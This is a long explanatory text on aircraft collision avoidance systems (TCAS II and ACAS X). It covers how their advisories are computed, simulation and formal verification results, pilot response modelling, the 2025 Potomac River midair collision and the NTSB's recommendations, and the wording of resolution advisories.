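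Expresso das Ilhas also reported that, according to a question in the Spanish parliament, the aircraft were less than two nautical miles apart when the pilots reacted. That is hard to reconcile with the manoeuvres, because at a closing speed of about 900 knots the aircraft would close two miles in 8 seconds, enough time for a standard descent of only about 160 feet. Either the pilots reacted earlier, or much of the climb and descent came after the aircraft had passed each other. Spain's accident investigation body, CIAIAC, has opened an investigation.

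TCAS II repeats its calculations throughout an encounter and can change the RA. It can strengthen a climb from 1,500 to 2,500 feet per minute, or reverse a climb into a descent. Designers expect a faster response to these later RAs because the crew is already alert. The simulations in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) used a three-second response delay for later RAs, and an acceleration of a third of g for strengthened ones.

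Late corrections achieve little even with that response. Strengthening a climb 8 seconds before the closest approach adds about 70 feet. If an RA reverses from climb to descend with 12 seconds left, the aircraft climbs for 3 more seconds and then needs almost 5 seconds, even at a third of g, to go from climb to full descent. By the closest approach, it is only about 30 feet below where it was when the RA changed. ICAO allows at most one reversal per threat to correct inadequate separation. In an encounter between two TCAS II units, only the one with the lower address can initiate it.

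ICAO also requires equipment installed since January 2014 to check whether its own aircraft is moving in the advised direction. If it is not, the system must use the aircraft's actual vertical speed instead of assuming that the pilot will comply. This addresses the last row of the table. Once a unit calculates that both aircraft are descending, it may be able to reverse the advice, so that the crew that was told to climb continues descending and the other crew climbs.

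### How ACAS X computes its advice

TCAS II follows set rules for what to advise in each kind of encounter. The designers of ACAS X instead specified what might happen and how bad each outcome would be, then used a computer to work out the best advice.

The vertical logic represents an encounter with five variables: the altitude difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. Each set of values is a state, and a probability model gives the states that could follow it. In this model, the other aircraft accelerates up or down at random, with small accelerations more likely than large ones.

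The pilot's response is also random. Katz and colleagues report that the delay follows a geometric distribution, so a pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of responding in each second. If that chance were 20%, the average delay would be 5 seconds, but about 33% of pilots would still not have responded after 5 seconds, and 7% after 12. The value of each advisory therefore reflects the possibility that the pilot will be late.

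The designers express their priorities as penalties and rewards. Rosenkrans (2014), in *ACAS X*, reported an example from Michael Castle, an engineer working for the FAA, in which a near midair collision (NMAC) has a weight of −1, an alert has a weight of −0.01, and being clear of conflict earns a reward of 0.0001. Strengthening or reversing an RA is also penalised.

With these weights, an alert is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than about one percentage point. Suppose the chance of an NMAC is 3% if the system waits another second and 0.5% if it alerts now. The expected costs are 0.03 for waiting and 0.015 for alerting, so the system alerts. If the chances are instead 0.8% and 0.1%, the costs are 0.008 and 0.011, so it waits.

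To find these expected costs, the computer uses dynamic programming, which starts at the end of the encounter and works backwards. At the closest approach, each state either is an NMAC or is not. One step earlier, the value of an advisory is its immediate cost plus the average value of the states it could lead to, if the system gives the best advice from then on. Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, write this as:

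*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *Q* is the value of advisory *a* in state *s*, *R* is the immediate reward (negative for a penalty), and *T* is the probability of moving to state *s*′. The maximum is over the advisories *a*′ available in *s*′, the sum is over all possible next states, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. The computer works backwards in time, repeating the calculation at each step, and stores the results in a table.

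The resulting advice can differ from a rule that a person would write. In a simplified version of the table that Katz and colleagues describe, the best choice at first is to wait when two aircraft are flying level at almost the same altitude, because it is unclear whether the other aircraft will end up above or below. The table also gives no advisory just before some collisions, when neither a climb nor a descent could prevent them.

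In flight, ACAS X looks up a score for each possible advisory every second, with lower scores being better. Its sensors cannot determine the state exactly, so the tracker supplies several possible states with a probability for each, and the system averages the scores, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the other aircraft will pass above and a 30% chance that it will pass below. If descending scores 0.05 in the first case and 0.40 in the second, its average is 0.155. If climbing scores 0.40 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, its average is 0.295, so descending is better. TCAS II would use only the tracker's single best estimate.

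ACAS X adds some penalties during the flight. A large penalty keeps it from choosing advisories that conflict with a coordination message, and another discourages descents near the ground. If there are several intruders, it scores each advisory against each intruder separately and picks the advisory whose worst score is least bad.

The same method can produce other kinds of manoeuvre. ACAS Xa, like TCAS II, gives only vertical advice because airliners generally manoeuvre better vertically than horizontally. Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues tested advice to speed up or slow down, which would keep air taxis and helicopters on their planned routes. In one set of encounters, speed advice alone had a risk ratio 6 to 69 times as high as those of vertical and horizontal advice, partly because slowing down only delays a head-on collision. Adding speed advice to vertical or horizontal advice reduced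 the risk slightly but produced many more alerts. The researchers also warned that a pilot may be unable to follow vertical, horizontal and speed instructions at once, so the benefit found in simulation might not occur in flight.

### Whether ACAS Xa is a neural network

The approved airliner version of ACAS X is a table of numbers with software that reads it, although some articles describe it as a neural network. The table does not change in flight. Katz and colleagues identify RTCA DO-385A as the industry standard for ACAS Xa and TSO-C219 as the matching FAA equipment standard. ACAS X standards give the logic as code in the Julia programming language.

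Because the table is large, researchers later trained neural networks to reproduce it using less memory. These networks became an early test case for methods of proving that a neural network behaves as intended, which may be why people confuse them with the approved system. Katz and colleagues describe the networks only as research and say that certifying systems that use machine learning will require new regulatory processes.

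### How much better ACAS Xa performs

ICAO reports that ACAS Xa would reduce the probability of an NMAC by about 20% compared with TCAS II version 7.1, with fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals. The figure comes from the safety simulation used in earlier studies of TCAS II. Lee and colleagues reproduce more detailed results from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which helped develop ACAS X.

| Measure | Encounters simulated | TCAS II 7.1 | ACAS Xa prototype | Reduction |
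|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMACs per 10,000 encounters, model of US airspace | 5,956,128 | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
| NMACs per 10,000 encounters, larger set | 75,173,906 | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
| NMACs per 10,000 encounters, high-risk set | 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |
| Alerts, counted by aircraft | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Alerts requiring a manoeuvre, level aircraft 500 feet apart | 175,184 | 14,912 | 9,919 | 33% |
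| Encounters in which the aircraft crossed in altitude | 293,101 | 3,196 | 1,582 | 51% |
| Reversals | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

The improvement in safety ranges from 17% to 54%, depending on the encounters. The reduction in alerts is also large, and may matter as much to crews. At the legal 500-foot spacing, ACAS Xa gives a third fewer RAs that require a manoeuvre.

Early expectations were higher. In 2014, Castle spoke of simulations in which the system might be 10 to 20 times better at avoiding NMACs. Rosenkrans reported in the same article that a prototype that also used ADS-B data had an NMAC probability 40% to 60% of TCAS II's and issued 30% to 40% fewer alerts. The later figures generally show a smaller gain in safety and a larger cut in alerts than the prototype's results. The designers may have traded some safety for fewer alerts, but the encounters also differed, so the figures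 cannot show whether they did.

ICAO also sets absolute targets, which Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues give as a risk ratio of no more than 0.18 when the other aircraft has no collision avoidance system and 0.04 when it has one. TCAS II's estimated ratios of about 0.13 and 0.016 already meet these targets, so ACAS Xa improves on a system that was good by this measure.

Besides running simulations, the developers flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests, according to Katz and colleagues, and used the data to correct both the system and the simulations. A nine-month evaluation of ACAS Xa on ordinary airline-type flights across the United States revealed problems with its traffic advisories and its tracker. Such trials are good at finding unwanted alerts, but they contain too few dangerous encounters to measure how often the system prevents a collision.

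### Searching for failures

Random simulations can take millions of encounters to produce a few near mid-air collisions. Lee and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to search for the most likely sequences of events that end in a near mid-air collision. The program controlled how the simulated pilots flew until they began responding to a resolution advisory (RA), and after that it controlled only their turns. The pilots began responding five seconds after the first RA and three seconds after later ones, and they followed the vertical advice exactly.

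The search tested an early ACAS Xa prototype in 100 encounters between two aircraft and found an NMAC in 18. The program was looking for movements that would defeat the system, and most of those it found are extremely unlikely in real flight, so 18% is not a failure rate.

Several failures happened because of the pilot's delay. In one, ACAS Xa advised the higher aircraft to climb, which was correct at that moment. Although the pilot complied exactly as the designers expected, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the response, so the pilot began climbing from below towards the other aircraft. ACAS Xa then reversed the RA, but the pilot's delay in responding to the reversal left too little time.

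Other simulated pilots continued their own manoeuvre against the RA during the five-second delay, then complied. ACAS Xa resolved most of these encounters, and usually failed only when the initial movement was very aggressive. The simulation did not include pilots who kept moving the wrong way after the delay, so it does not show how ACAS Xa would handle the case in the last row of the earlier table.

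With three aircraft, the search found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, each aircraft received conflicting coordination messages from the other two. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages normally stays level while the others climb or descend, but here all three were instructed to stay level, so none gained vertical separation. The developers already knew of this weakness, which also concerned the TCAS II team.

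Lee and colleagues then searched for encounters in which one system failed and the other succeeded. Starting from 2,700 initial situations, they examined 27,000 simulated paths in each direction of the comparison. ACAS Xa alone failed in 28 paths, from 10 of the initial situations, and TCAS II alone failed in 39, from 22.

ACAS Xa sometimes failed because it alerted later than TCAS II, which avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. In one TCAS II failure, two aircraft approached head-on at the same altitude. They crossed in altitude just as TCAS II issued its first RAs, so complying brought them closer together. TCAS II reversed the RAs, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots responded, and then a third time while following the new advice. ACAS Xa avoided this by choosing a direction slightly earlier and keeping to it.

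### What the proofs cover

A search can find failures but cannot show that none remain, whereas a formal proof can rule them out for a mathematical model of the encounter. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, explain that nobody can check the real system directly this way because its main table has more than 29 million regions between stored values, which would create at least half a trillion cases.

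Researchers therefore prove that certain regions are safe, meaning that an NMAC cannot occur if the aircraft is in the region and its pilot follows the advisory in any permitted way. An ACAS X advisory is then safe if it keeps the aircraft in such a region. Earlier proofs assumed that the other aircraft would fly straight at a constant speed. Cleaveland and colleagues relaxed this assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots who choose independently. The other pilot can change vertical speed in some versions and horizontal direction in one, always within set limits.

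They proved that under stated conditions the first pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents an NMAC, whatever the other pilot does within those limits. The limits are necessary because no strategy can guarantee escape from an aircraft that manoeuvres better. The result does not guarantee that a surprised pilot will choose that manoeuvre or begin it in time.

*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) builds on the earlier model. It shows how to transfer a proof from one mathematical description of the safe region to another without redoing it in full, and notes that the original ACAS X models are safe only under assumptions, including one about the pilot's reaction time.

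### Pilots who weigh the advice

In *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters*, Lee and Wolpert (2011) challenged the use of a fixed pilot model, which assumes that every pilot will wait five seconds and then comply exactly. They cited a Boston-area study in which only 13% of responses met that standard and 23% were in the opposite direction.

From interviews with pilots, Lee and Wolpert concluded that crews combine the RA with what they see outside and on their instruments. They represented a pilot's preferences with a formula:

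*u* = α₁ log(δ + *d*) − α₂|*z* − *a*| − α₃|*T* − *a*|

The first term, in which δ is a small constant, rewards a larger minimum distance *d* from the other aircraft. Because of the logarithm, extra distance matters most when the aircraft would pass very close together. The second term penalises changing the vertical speed from its current value *z* to the chosen value *a*, because pilots prefer to stay on course. The third penalises departing from the advised vertical speed *T*. Avoiding a collision has the largest weight and obeying TCAS the smallest, so a pilot who expects a comfortable miss may have good reason to ignore an RA.

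The result also depends on what the other pilot does. Lee and Wolpert modelled this with level-K reasoning. A level-0 pilot chooses a vertical speed at random, usually near the advised one. A level-1 pilot looks for the best response to a level-0 pilot, and a level-2 pilot for the best response to a level-1 pilot. Lee and Wolpert set all their simulated pilots to level 2. Their model produces a range of possible flight paths, whereas TCAS II's calculations include only one.

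In these simulations, poorer observations by the pilot reduced the distance between the aircraft more than poorer TCAS sensor data did. This is only weak evidence that improving the cockpit display would help more than improving the sensors, because Lee and Wolpert set the weights by hand and gave the least weight to obeying TCAS, which probably contributed to the result. They also used a simplified TCAS, excluded encounters with strengthened or reversed RAs, and kept the five-second delay. The study shows how to model pilots who exercise judgement, but its figures do not reliably predict their behaviour.

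The underlying criticism does not depend on those figures. If the cry-wolf effect leads pilots to ignore RAs, the system's design affects the very response that its calculations need to predict. Lee and Wolpert argue that the problem with a high false alarm rate is how pilots respond to it, and that the rate is not necessarily bad in itself. A designer who only counts false alarms, or who assumes that pilots will always comply, can miss this effect.

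ACAS X addresses part of the criticism. It allows for late responses when it rates an advisory, and its lower alert rate gives crews fewer reasons to doubt an RA. It also updates its calculation every second with the aircraft's actual vertical speed, so if a pilot climbs instead of descending, the next calculation starts from the climb. It can therefore react to a wrong response, but its published delay model does not predict one. It also leaves out the possibility that a pilot sees the other aircraft and decides that the RA is unnecessary. The model treats the other aircraft's movement as random and does not include its pilot's reasoning about what the first aircraft will do.

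Both TCAS II and ACAS X broadcast information about every RA, and safety organisations collect it along with the paths of the aircraft. Designers could use these records to improve the model's estimates of how long pilots take to respond and how often they move the wrong way, and then recompute the table. Installing a new table is much easier than rewriting TCAS II's rules. But if the new advice changed how pilots respond, designers would have to measure the responses and recompute the table again.

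## Deciding where the system stays silent: the 2025 Potomac River collision

Designers of a collision avoidance system must decide where it gives no advice. TCAS II issues no resolution advisories (RAs) below about 1,000 feet above the ground, a cut-off called an inhibit altitude. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and a US Army helicopter collided well below that height over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the alerts each crew received and presents simulations of the alerts that other equipment or lower inhibit altitudes would have produced.

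### Why alerts stop near the ground

TCAS II uses the aircraft's radio altimeter to measure its height above the ground. It stops issuing RAs below 900 feet in a descent and starts issuing them at 1,100 feet in a climb. The gap keeps the system from switching back and forth when an aircraft flies level near 1,000 feet. On a standard 3-degree glidepath, an airliner at 900 feet is a little under 3 nautical miles from the runway, so its crew can't receive an RA for roughly the last minute of the flight. Traffic advisories (TAs) continue, but they aren't announced aloud below 400 feet in a descent or below 600 feet in a climb.

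One reason for these limits was that, under the original ones, aircraft waiting on the ground to take off set off RAs in arriving aircraft. Transponders can now report whether an aircraft is on the ground or in the air, which makes those alerts easier to prevent, but nobody adjusted the limits afterwards.

Other reasons for inhibiting RAs at low altitude still apply. A few hundred feet above the ground, an aircraft can't safely avoid a collision by descending, so a useful RA will usually tell the crew to climb or to stop descending. An arriving crew that climbs has to abandon its landing and may fly towards other aircraft that are taking off. Aircraft also pass close to each other more often near airports, frequently because one pilot has agreed to watch the other aircraft and keep clear of it. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the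 NTSB's board, Wagner (2026) described the inhibit altitudes as a trade-off to minimise nuisance alerts.

### The alerts before the collision

Flight 5342, a CRJ700 regional jet flown by PSA Airlines, was approaching Reagan National Airport from the south at night. The controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1. This required a circling approach, in which the pilots fly towards one runway, then turn by eye to line up with another. The helicopter, a Black Hawk, was heading south along the river on a pilot evaluation flight, and its crew was using night vision goggles.

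The limits of the alerting systems contributed to the accident but were not its main cause. The NTSB chiefly blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route too close to the runway 33 approach and failing to act on evidence of the risk, and the air traffic system for relying too heavily on pilots to keep apart by eye. A helicopter at the route's 200-foot ceiling over the river's east bank would have passed only about 75 feet below a landing aeroplane. The helicopter crew reported the airliner in sight but had probably identified a different aircraft, and their altimeters probably read about 100 feet low. One controller handled both helicopters and airliners, although enough staff were present to divide the work.

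| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 117 | The controller tells the helicopter crew about the airliner, 6.5 nautical miles away, but they do not receive the word "circling". The instructor pilot reports the traffic in sight. |
| 30 | The airliner is turning towards runway 33 at 500 feet. |
| 26 | A conflict alert begins in the control tower. |
| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the airliner in sight. |
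| 19 | TCAS II in the airliner announces "Traffic, traffic". The aircraft are about 1 nautical mile apart. |
| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the airliner. One of its pilots briefly presses the transmit switch, which blocks the words "pass behind". |
| 15 | The instructor pilot again reports an aircraft in sight. |
| 1 | The airliner's pilots react and pull up. |

The airliner was at 448 feet when the TA sounded. If it had been 50 feet lower, the alert would have had no sound. Neither pilot mentioned it. The airline's manual told crews to look for the traffic but not to manoeuvre on a TA alone. Crews who follow that rule above 900 feet still get an RA if the danger grows. The system issues no RAs below that height, so these pilots could avoid the helicopter only if they saw it or the controller intervened.

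The manual also gave the 900-foot limit, and the traffic display shows "TA ONLY" when the system is in that mode. Even so, the NTSB wrote that many of the airline's pilots it interviewed were unaware of the limit. The evidence is thin, since investigators asked only five pilots, one of whom gave the correct altitude. A pilot who does not know the limit could take the absence of an RA to mean that the traffic poses little danger. The cockpit recording does not show whether this crew did so.

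Both pilots were busy. The captain was turning to line up with the runway while controlling speed and descent. The first officer was monitoring the approach and watching another aircraft take off from runway 1. Investigators had two of the airline's crews fly similar approaches in a simulator and rate their workload from 1 to 10. They rated the straight approach to runway 1 at 1 or 2. When they flew the circling approach, received a TA at about the same point and searched for traffic for five seconds, one crew gave ratings of 4 and 5. Both pilots in the other crew gave a 7, which the scale classes as intolerable. After starting the search, their captain found that the aeroplane was too high and decided to abandon the landing. The test had only two crews, one captain knew from the accident where to look, and the simulator did not reproduce that night's gusting wind.

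Even a prompt search might have failed. If TCAS II had a bearing for the helicopter, the traffic display would probably have shown it straight ahead and 200 feet lower, but the flight recorder does not show whether it had one. For about nine seconds after the TA, the helicopter's lights were hard to distinguish from the city lights behind them. Because the helicopter was on a collision course, it also barely moved across the windscreen. According to FAA guidance, a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to identify an approaching aircraft, recognise the danger and complete an evasive manoeuvre. That would have left only six or seven seconds after the TA to find the helicopter. The crew could also hear the controller asking the helicopter's pilots about a "CRJ", and may have concluded that those pilots were already keeping clear.

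The helicopter had no built-in traffic alerting system, and no rule required one. Its crew had tablets with ForeFlight, a navigation application that can show nearby traffic. The NTSB calculated that ForeFlight could have displayed an alert 48 seconds before the collision, giving the airliner's position as straight ahead, 2 miles away and 500 feet higher. ForeFlight could also have spoken the alert, although the helicopter was then only 9 feet above the height below which the application stops giving voice alerts. But the crew's helmets could not receive the tablet's sound, and the cabin was too noisy to hear it without a connection. Pilots from the same unit usually strapped the tablets to their thighs and said that low flying on these routes was too demanding for them to watch the screen.

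The tower's conflict alert came before the airliner's TA, but controllers there heard such alerts often. The system presents every conflict the same way, whatever its severity. The NTSB cites a study of 607 conflict alerts at 22 air traffic facilities, in which controllers did not respond to 44% of those near airports. Estimates of the proportion of nuisance alerts range from 81% to 87%. The controller responded to this alert after about six seconds, once he had finished an exchange with another helicopter. He asked a question instead of issuing the standard safety alert, which would have given the traffic's position and an instruction to avoid it.

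### What other equipment would have changed

The investigators first simulated a traffic display that uses ADS-B In. In the airliner, it would have announced "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" 59 seconds before the collision and given a second alert 35 seconds before it. The alerts would have worked even though the helicopter was not broadcasting its position, because radar was tracking it through its transponder and ground stations can send radar positions to aircraft with ADS-B In. No certified ADS-B In product was available for the CRJ700 at the time.

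The extra 40 seconds would have been valuable, because the first alert would have come before the airliner's final turn and told the pilots where to look. In flight trials, traffic alerts made a visual search about eight times as effective. But the crew would still have had to find the helicopter against the city lights, or ask the controller about it. This kind of display does not recommend manoeuvres, and the FAA advises pilots not to use it to separate themselves from other traffic. The simulation shows that the crew would have known about the helicopter sooner, but it does not estimate how likely they would have been to avoid it.

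MIT Lincoln Laboratory then simulated TCAS II and ACAS X with different limits. It ran each case at least 100 times with varying surveillance errors and counted near midair collisions (NMACs). The reductions below are relative to TCAS II with its existing limits.

| Equipment simulated | Alerting in this encounter | Reduction in NMAC risk |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa in the airliner, existing limits | TA about 8 seconds earlier, no RA | No figure given |
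| TCAS II in the airliner, RAs allowed down to 300 feet | RAs possible for the airliner | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa in the airliner, RAs allowed down to 300 feet | RAs possible for the airliner | More than 90% |
| ACAS Xr in the helicopter, TCAS II with existing limits in the airliner | RAs possible for the helicopter | More than 50% |

These results suggest that the inhibit altitude mattered more than the choice of system. At the existing inhibit altitude, switching to ACAS Xa would only have produced an earlier TA. Lowering the inhibit altitude would have removed about two thirds of the risk even with TCAS II, and ACAS Xa's optimised logic would have removed much of the rest.

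The simulated pilots never manoeuvred in response to a TA, so the earlier TA could not affect the outcome. This follows the airline's rule, but it leaves out any benefit from a crew finding the traffic sooner. The simulated pilots also obeyed every RA after the usual five seconds, or three for a later one. The NTSB thought the airliner's crew would probably have followed an RA, because the airline had trained them to do so. It did not test whether they would have responded within five seconds while turning onto a short final approach.

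The pilot's response delay matters a great deal at this height. The airliner was descending at about 450 feet per minute. Suppose the crew had received a climb RA 15 seconds before the collision, the shortest nominal warning time in TCAS II. If the pilot had started a standard climb after 5 seconds, the airliner would have been about 260 feet higher at the time of the collision. If the pilot had taken 10 seconds, the gain would have been slightly under 100 feet, about the vertical limit that defines an NMAC.

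The helicopter result is less certain because it is based on a draft of ACAS Xr. That draft tracks traffic but gives no alerts when the helicopter is below 200 feet, so it could not alert in some of the runs. Lincoln Laboratory expected a significantly greater benefit if the cut-off were 100 feet. A helicopter system has to work at low altitude to help on routes like this one, where the published ceiling was 200 feet.

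All these figures come from one encounter with small variations. They show that lower limits could have helped in this accident, but not how much such limits would reduce collisions in general or how many other crews would get unnecessary alerts.

### How many unnecessary alerts lower limits might bring

Ground receivers recorded 366 RAs involving all kinds of traffic within 10 nautical miles of Reagan National between April 2023 and March 2025, or about 15 a month. That is several times the normal rate in Aireon's analysis of the March 2025 false alerts, perhaps because the two counts cover different areas. Lincoln Laboratory could confidently identify the other aircraft in 123 of the RAs. In 56 of those it was a helicopter, nearly always a police or medical one. From February 2020 to February 2025, the airport's rate was 13.9 RAs per 10,000 flights, below the national average of 21.7.

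To reduce nuisance alerts for crews, the system issues no RAs below the inhibit altitude, so an airport can have a low RA rate and still have a high collision risk near its runways. The FAA's data-sharing programme had identified clusters of RAs farther up and down the river, but could not detect similar events closer to the airport. TAs continue at lower heights, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not record them in their airlines' flight data programmes. PSA Airlines required its pilots to report RAs but not TAs.

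The recorded TAs give some idea of how many RAs the altitude limit suppressed. From 2021 to 2024, helicopters near the airport triggered 5,328 recorded TAs in airliners, about 111 a month, but only 78 RAs, fewer than 2 a month. Some of these TAs would have become RAs if the limit had been lower, but others involved traffic that would never have come close enough to trigger one.

Radar data give a rough range for how many arrivals would receive an RA. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or 390 times a month. If every one of these encounters produced an RA, about 1 arrival in 30 would receive one, which would be unworkable. Only 210 of them brought the aircraft within 600 feet horizontally and 400 feet vertically. If only those produced RAs, the rate would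 be closer to 1 arrival in 2,000. The true number would depend on how fast the aircraft were converging and on the alerting logic, and some of these encounters took place above the present limit.

Some of the additional RAs would be necessary. In more than half of the 78 recorded helicopter RAs, the helicopter may have been above its permitted altitude. A crew can also follow an RA and still complete the approach. In April 2024, an airliner crew approaching runway 19 received an RA because of a helicopter about 300 feet below. The pilots adjusted their rate of descent as instructed, heard "Clear of conflict", returned to the glidepath and landed. But an airliner at an altitude of 300 feet is only about a mile from the runway, and its crew would have much less time to recover the approach.

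A lower limit is more plausible with ACAS Xa because it reduces the overall alert rate by 65% compared with TCAS II, according to FAA studies cited by the NTSB. But those studies used the existing limits, so the reduction might be smaller close to the runway, where aircraft routinely pass near each other.

There is a strong case for studying lower limits, but the evidence does not yet justify enabling RAs down to 300 feet everywhere. It does not show how many RAs ordinary, safe approaches would produce, or how many of those would cause crews to abandon a landing. Investigators could learn much of this by replaying recorded traffic through ACAS Xa with several limits. Collisions are so rare compared with close passes that most of the added RAs would be unnecessary even if the results were good. The decision therefore depends on whether the added RAs would be few and mild enough for crews to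 keep obeying them.

### Recommendations and legislation

The NTSB did not ask the FAA to lower the limits immediately. It recommended that the FAA evaluate lower TA and RA limits for ACAS Xa and, if these proved safe, require aircraft that must carry TCAS to have them. Its other main recommendations on alerting were to:

- require ADS-B In, with a traffic display and alerts that pilots can hear, wherever aircraft must already have ADS-B Out, and require the same of military aircraft
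- require the appropriate version of ACAS X on new aircraft that are subject to the TCAS rules, and retrofit existing ones
- add the traffic's direction, distance, relative altitude and vertical movement to the spoken TA, and show its direction of travel on the display
- finish the ACAS Xr standard, then require the system on all helicopters in the controlled airspace around the busiest US airports
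- make the tower's conflict alerts reflect the severity of the conflict
- notify everyone involved after an RA or NMAC, since a helicopter crew without TCAS may never learn that it triggered an airliner's RA

The NTSB (2026) sent its recommendations to the FAA's administrator on 17 February. Several depended on equipment not yet in service. When the NTSB completed its report in January 2026, no ACAS Xa system was in operational use, and no US rule required airlines to replace TCAS II. Boeing and Airbus had waited for European approval, which came only in 2025. ACAS Xr had neither a final standard nor hardware. ADS-B In displays already existed for many aircraft, so the recommendation on ADS-B In could take effect sooner.

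The FAA's position on ADS-B In has also changed. In November 2024, two months before the collision, it told the NTSB it would not pursue further ADS-B requirements for operators. At the NTSB's hearing after the collision, a senior FAA official said the agency supported requiring ADS-B In both on new aircraft and in airspace where ADS-B Out is mandatory.

Members of Congress introduced two bills in response to the accident. According to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), an article from the pilots' union ALPA, the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, which would extend the use of ADS-B In. The union supports wider use of ADS-B In. The NTSB objected that the other bill, the ALERT Act, would not fully implement the board's recommendations, and again pointed to the alert that ADS-B In could have given 59 seconds before the collision.

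## Wording and presenting the advice

A user may need to learn four things from an alert: that something is wrong, where the danger is, what to do and how urgently. Most alerts convey only some of these. "Traffic, traffic" warns a pilot that another aircraft is near, but its position appears only on the display, so the NTSB wants the spoken alert to include it. "Climb, climb" gives the pilot an action but not the other aircraft's position. A car's collision tone conveys urgency and little else, so the driver has to look up to find out the rest. Software on a ship can also show the reasons for a recommended turn, because the officer has minutes to read them.

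Leaving details out of an instruction is often sensible because extra words delay the response, but the user may guess the missing details wrongly. For years, one of the most common TCAS II instructions omitted the direction in which to manoeuvre.

### How the cockpit shows an RA

On the vertical speed indicator, zero means level flight, with climb rates above it and descent rates below. When the resolution advisory (RA) is "Climb, climb", the green arc is well above zero. When it is "Level off, level off" during a climb, the red arc covers the climb rates and a small green arc is near zero. Some airliners instead show the nose-up or nose-down angles to avoid on the attitude display.

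Colour and wording also distinguish the amber traffic advisory (TA), which is a caution, from the red RA, which is a command. Some RAs, however, only forbid a change. "Monitor vertical speed" means the aircraft's present vertical speed is acceptable and the pilot must keep the needle out of the red. Such RAs made up nearly half of all RAs below 5,000 feet in British and French radar data from 2009, according to EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010).

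### An automation surprise

An automation surprise occurs when a system does something its user did not expect or cannot explain. *Automation Surprises*, a 1997 handbook chapter by Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings, draws largely on research with airline pilots. It traces these surprises to gaps in users' understanding of the system, combined with weak feedback about what the system is doing and will do next. Training can improve users' understanding, but the feedback depends on the designer.

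TCAS II normally leaves the flying to the pilot, so the surprise comes when the crew misunderstands an instruction, believes it is complying, and then receives a second instruction that makes no sense to it.

In March 2003, an Airbus A320 in French airspace was climbing at about 3,000 feet per minute towards its cleared altitude of 26,000 feet, while another A320 approached in level flight at 27,000 feet. The controller had planned an ordinary 1,000-foot separation, but TCAS II projected that the climb would continue past 26,000 feet. At roughly 25,000 feet, the climbing crew heard "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". This resolution advisory (RA) required them to reduce their climb to 1,000 feet per minute, but they increased it to more than 6,000 feet per minute.

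TCAS II then changed the RA to "Descend". The crew followed it, but stopping a climb of 6,000 feet per minute at a quarter of g takes about 12 seconds and another 600 feet. The aircraft overshot its cleared altitude by 1,200 feet and passed through the other aircraft's original level. The other crew received an RA to climb. The two aircraft passed 300 feet apart vertically and 0.8 nautical miles apart horizontally. In simulations that EUROCONTROL describes, a correct response to the first RA would have let the climbing aircraft level off as planned, and the other crew would have received no RA.

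A similar event followed in February 2005. An A320 crew told to limit its climb to 1,000 feet per minute climbed at 7,500 feet per minute instead and passed another jet at the same altitude, 1.6 nautical miles away.

### Why crews went the wrong way

An earlier version of TCAS II used the instructions "Reduce climb, reduce climb" and "Reduce descent, reduce descent". Crews sometimes missed the word "reduce" and heard an order to climb or descend. Version 7.0 replaced these instructions with "Adjust vertical speed", which did not specify a direction. Wrong-way responses continued, and Arino, Vallauri and colleagues (2007) investigated why in *CP115 (LOLO) Evaluation Report*, a study for EUROCONTROL.

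They considered the display the main cause. An "Adjust" RA could limit vertical speed to 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet per minute. When it limited a climb to 1,000 feet per minute, the green area lay above zero, as it does for "Climb, climb". Some pilots had learned to move towards whichever side of zero was green, so they pulled the nose up when they needed to push it down.

Data from one airline's A320s support this explanation. Fewer than 1% of "Adjust" RAs produced a wrong-way response when the limit was zero, compared with 4% to 7% for each of the other three limits. The spoken words were the same in all four cases, so they cannot explain the difference.

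In a computer test without the RA display, about half the pilots did nothing when they heard "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", even though major airlines had been teaching that "adjust" means "reduce". In a later simulator trial, pilots responded to an RA forbidding descent about a second sooner when they heard "Level off" than when they heard "Adjust" with the same display.

### Testing "Level off"

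The proposed solution replaced all four limits with one. "Level off, level off" always means reducing the vertical speed to zero and staying level until "Clear of conflict" or another RA. The change fixed the wording and moved the green area back to zero.

Arino and colleagues first estimated how much danger the old instruction created. French incident reports for 2004 and 2005 contained 15 wrong-way responses that took an aircraft through its cleared altitude, in 3.93 million flight hours. The aircraft passed on average 550 feet apart vertically and 1.06 nautical miles (6,441 feet) apart horizontally. The study divided the limits that define a near midair collision (NMAC) by these averages, and assumed that one NMAC in ten would be a collision:

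(100 / 550) × (500 / 6,441) × 0.1 ≈ 0.0014

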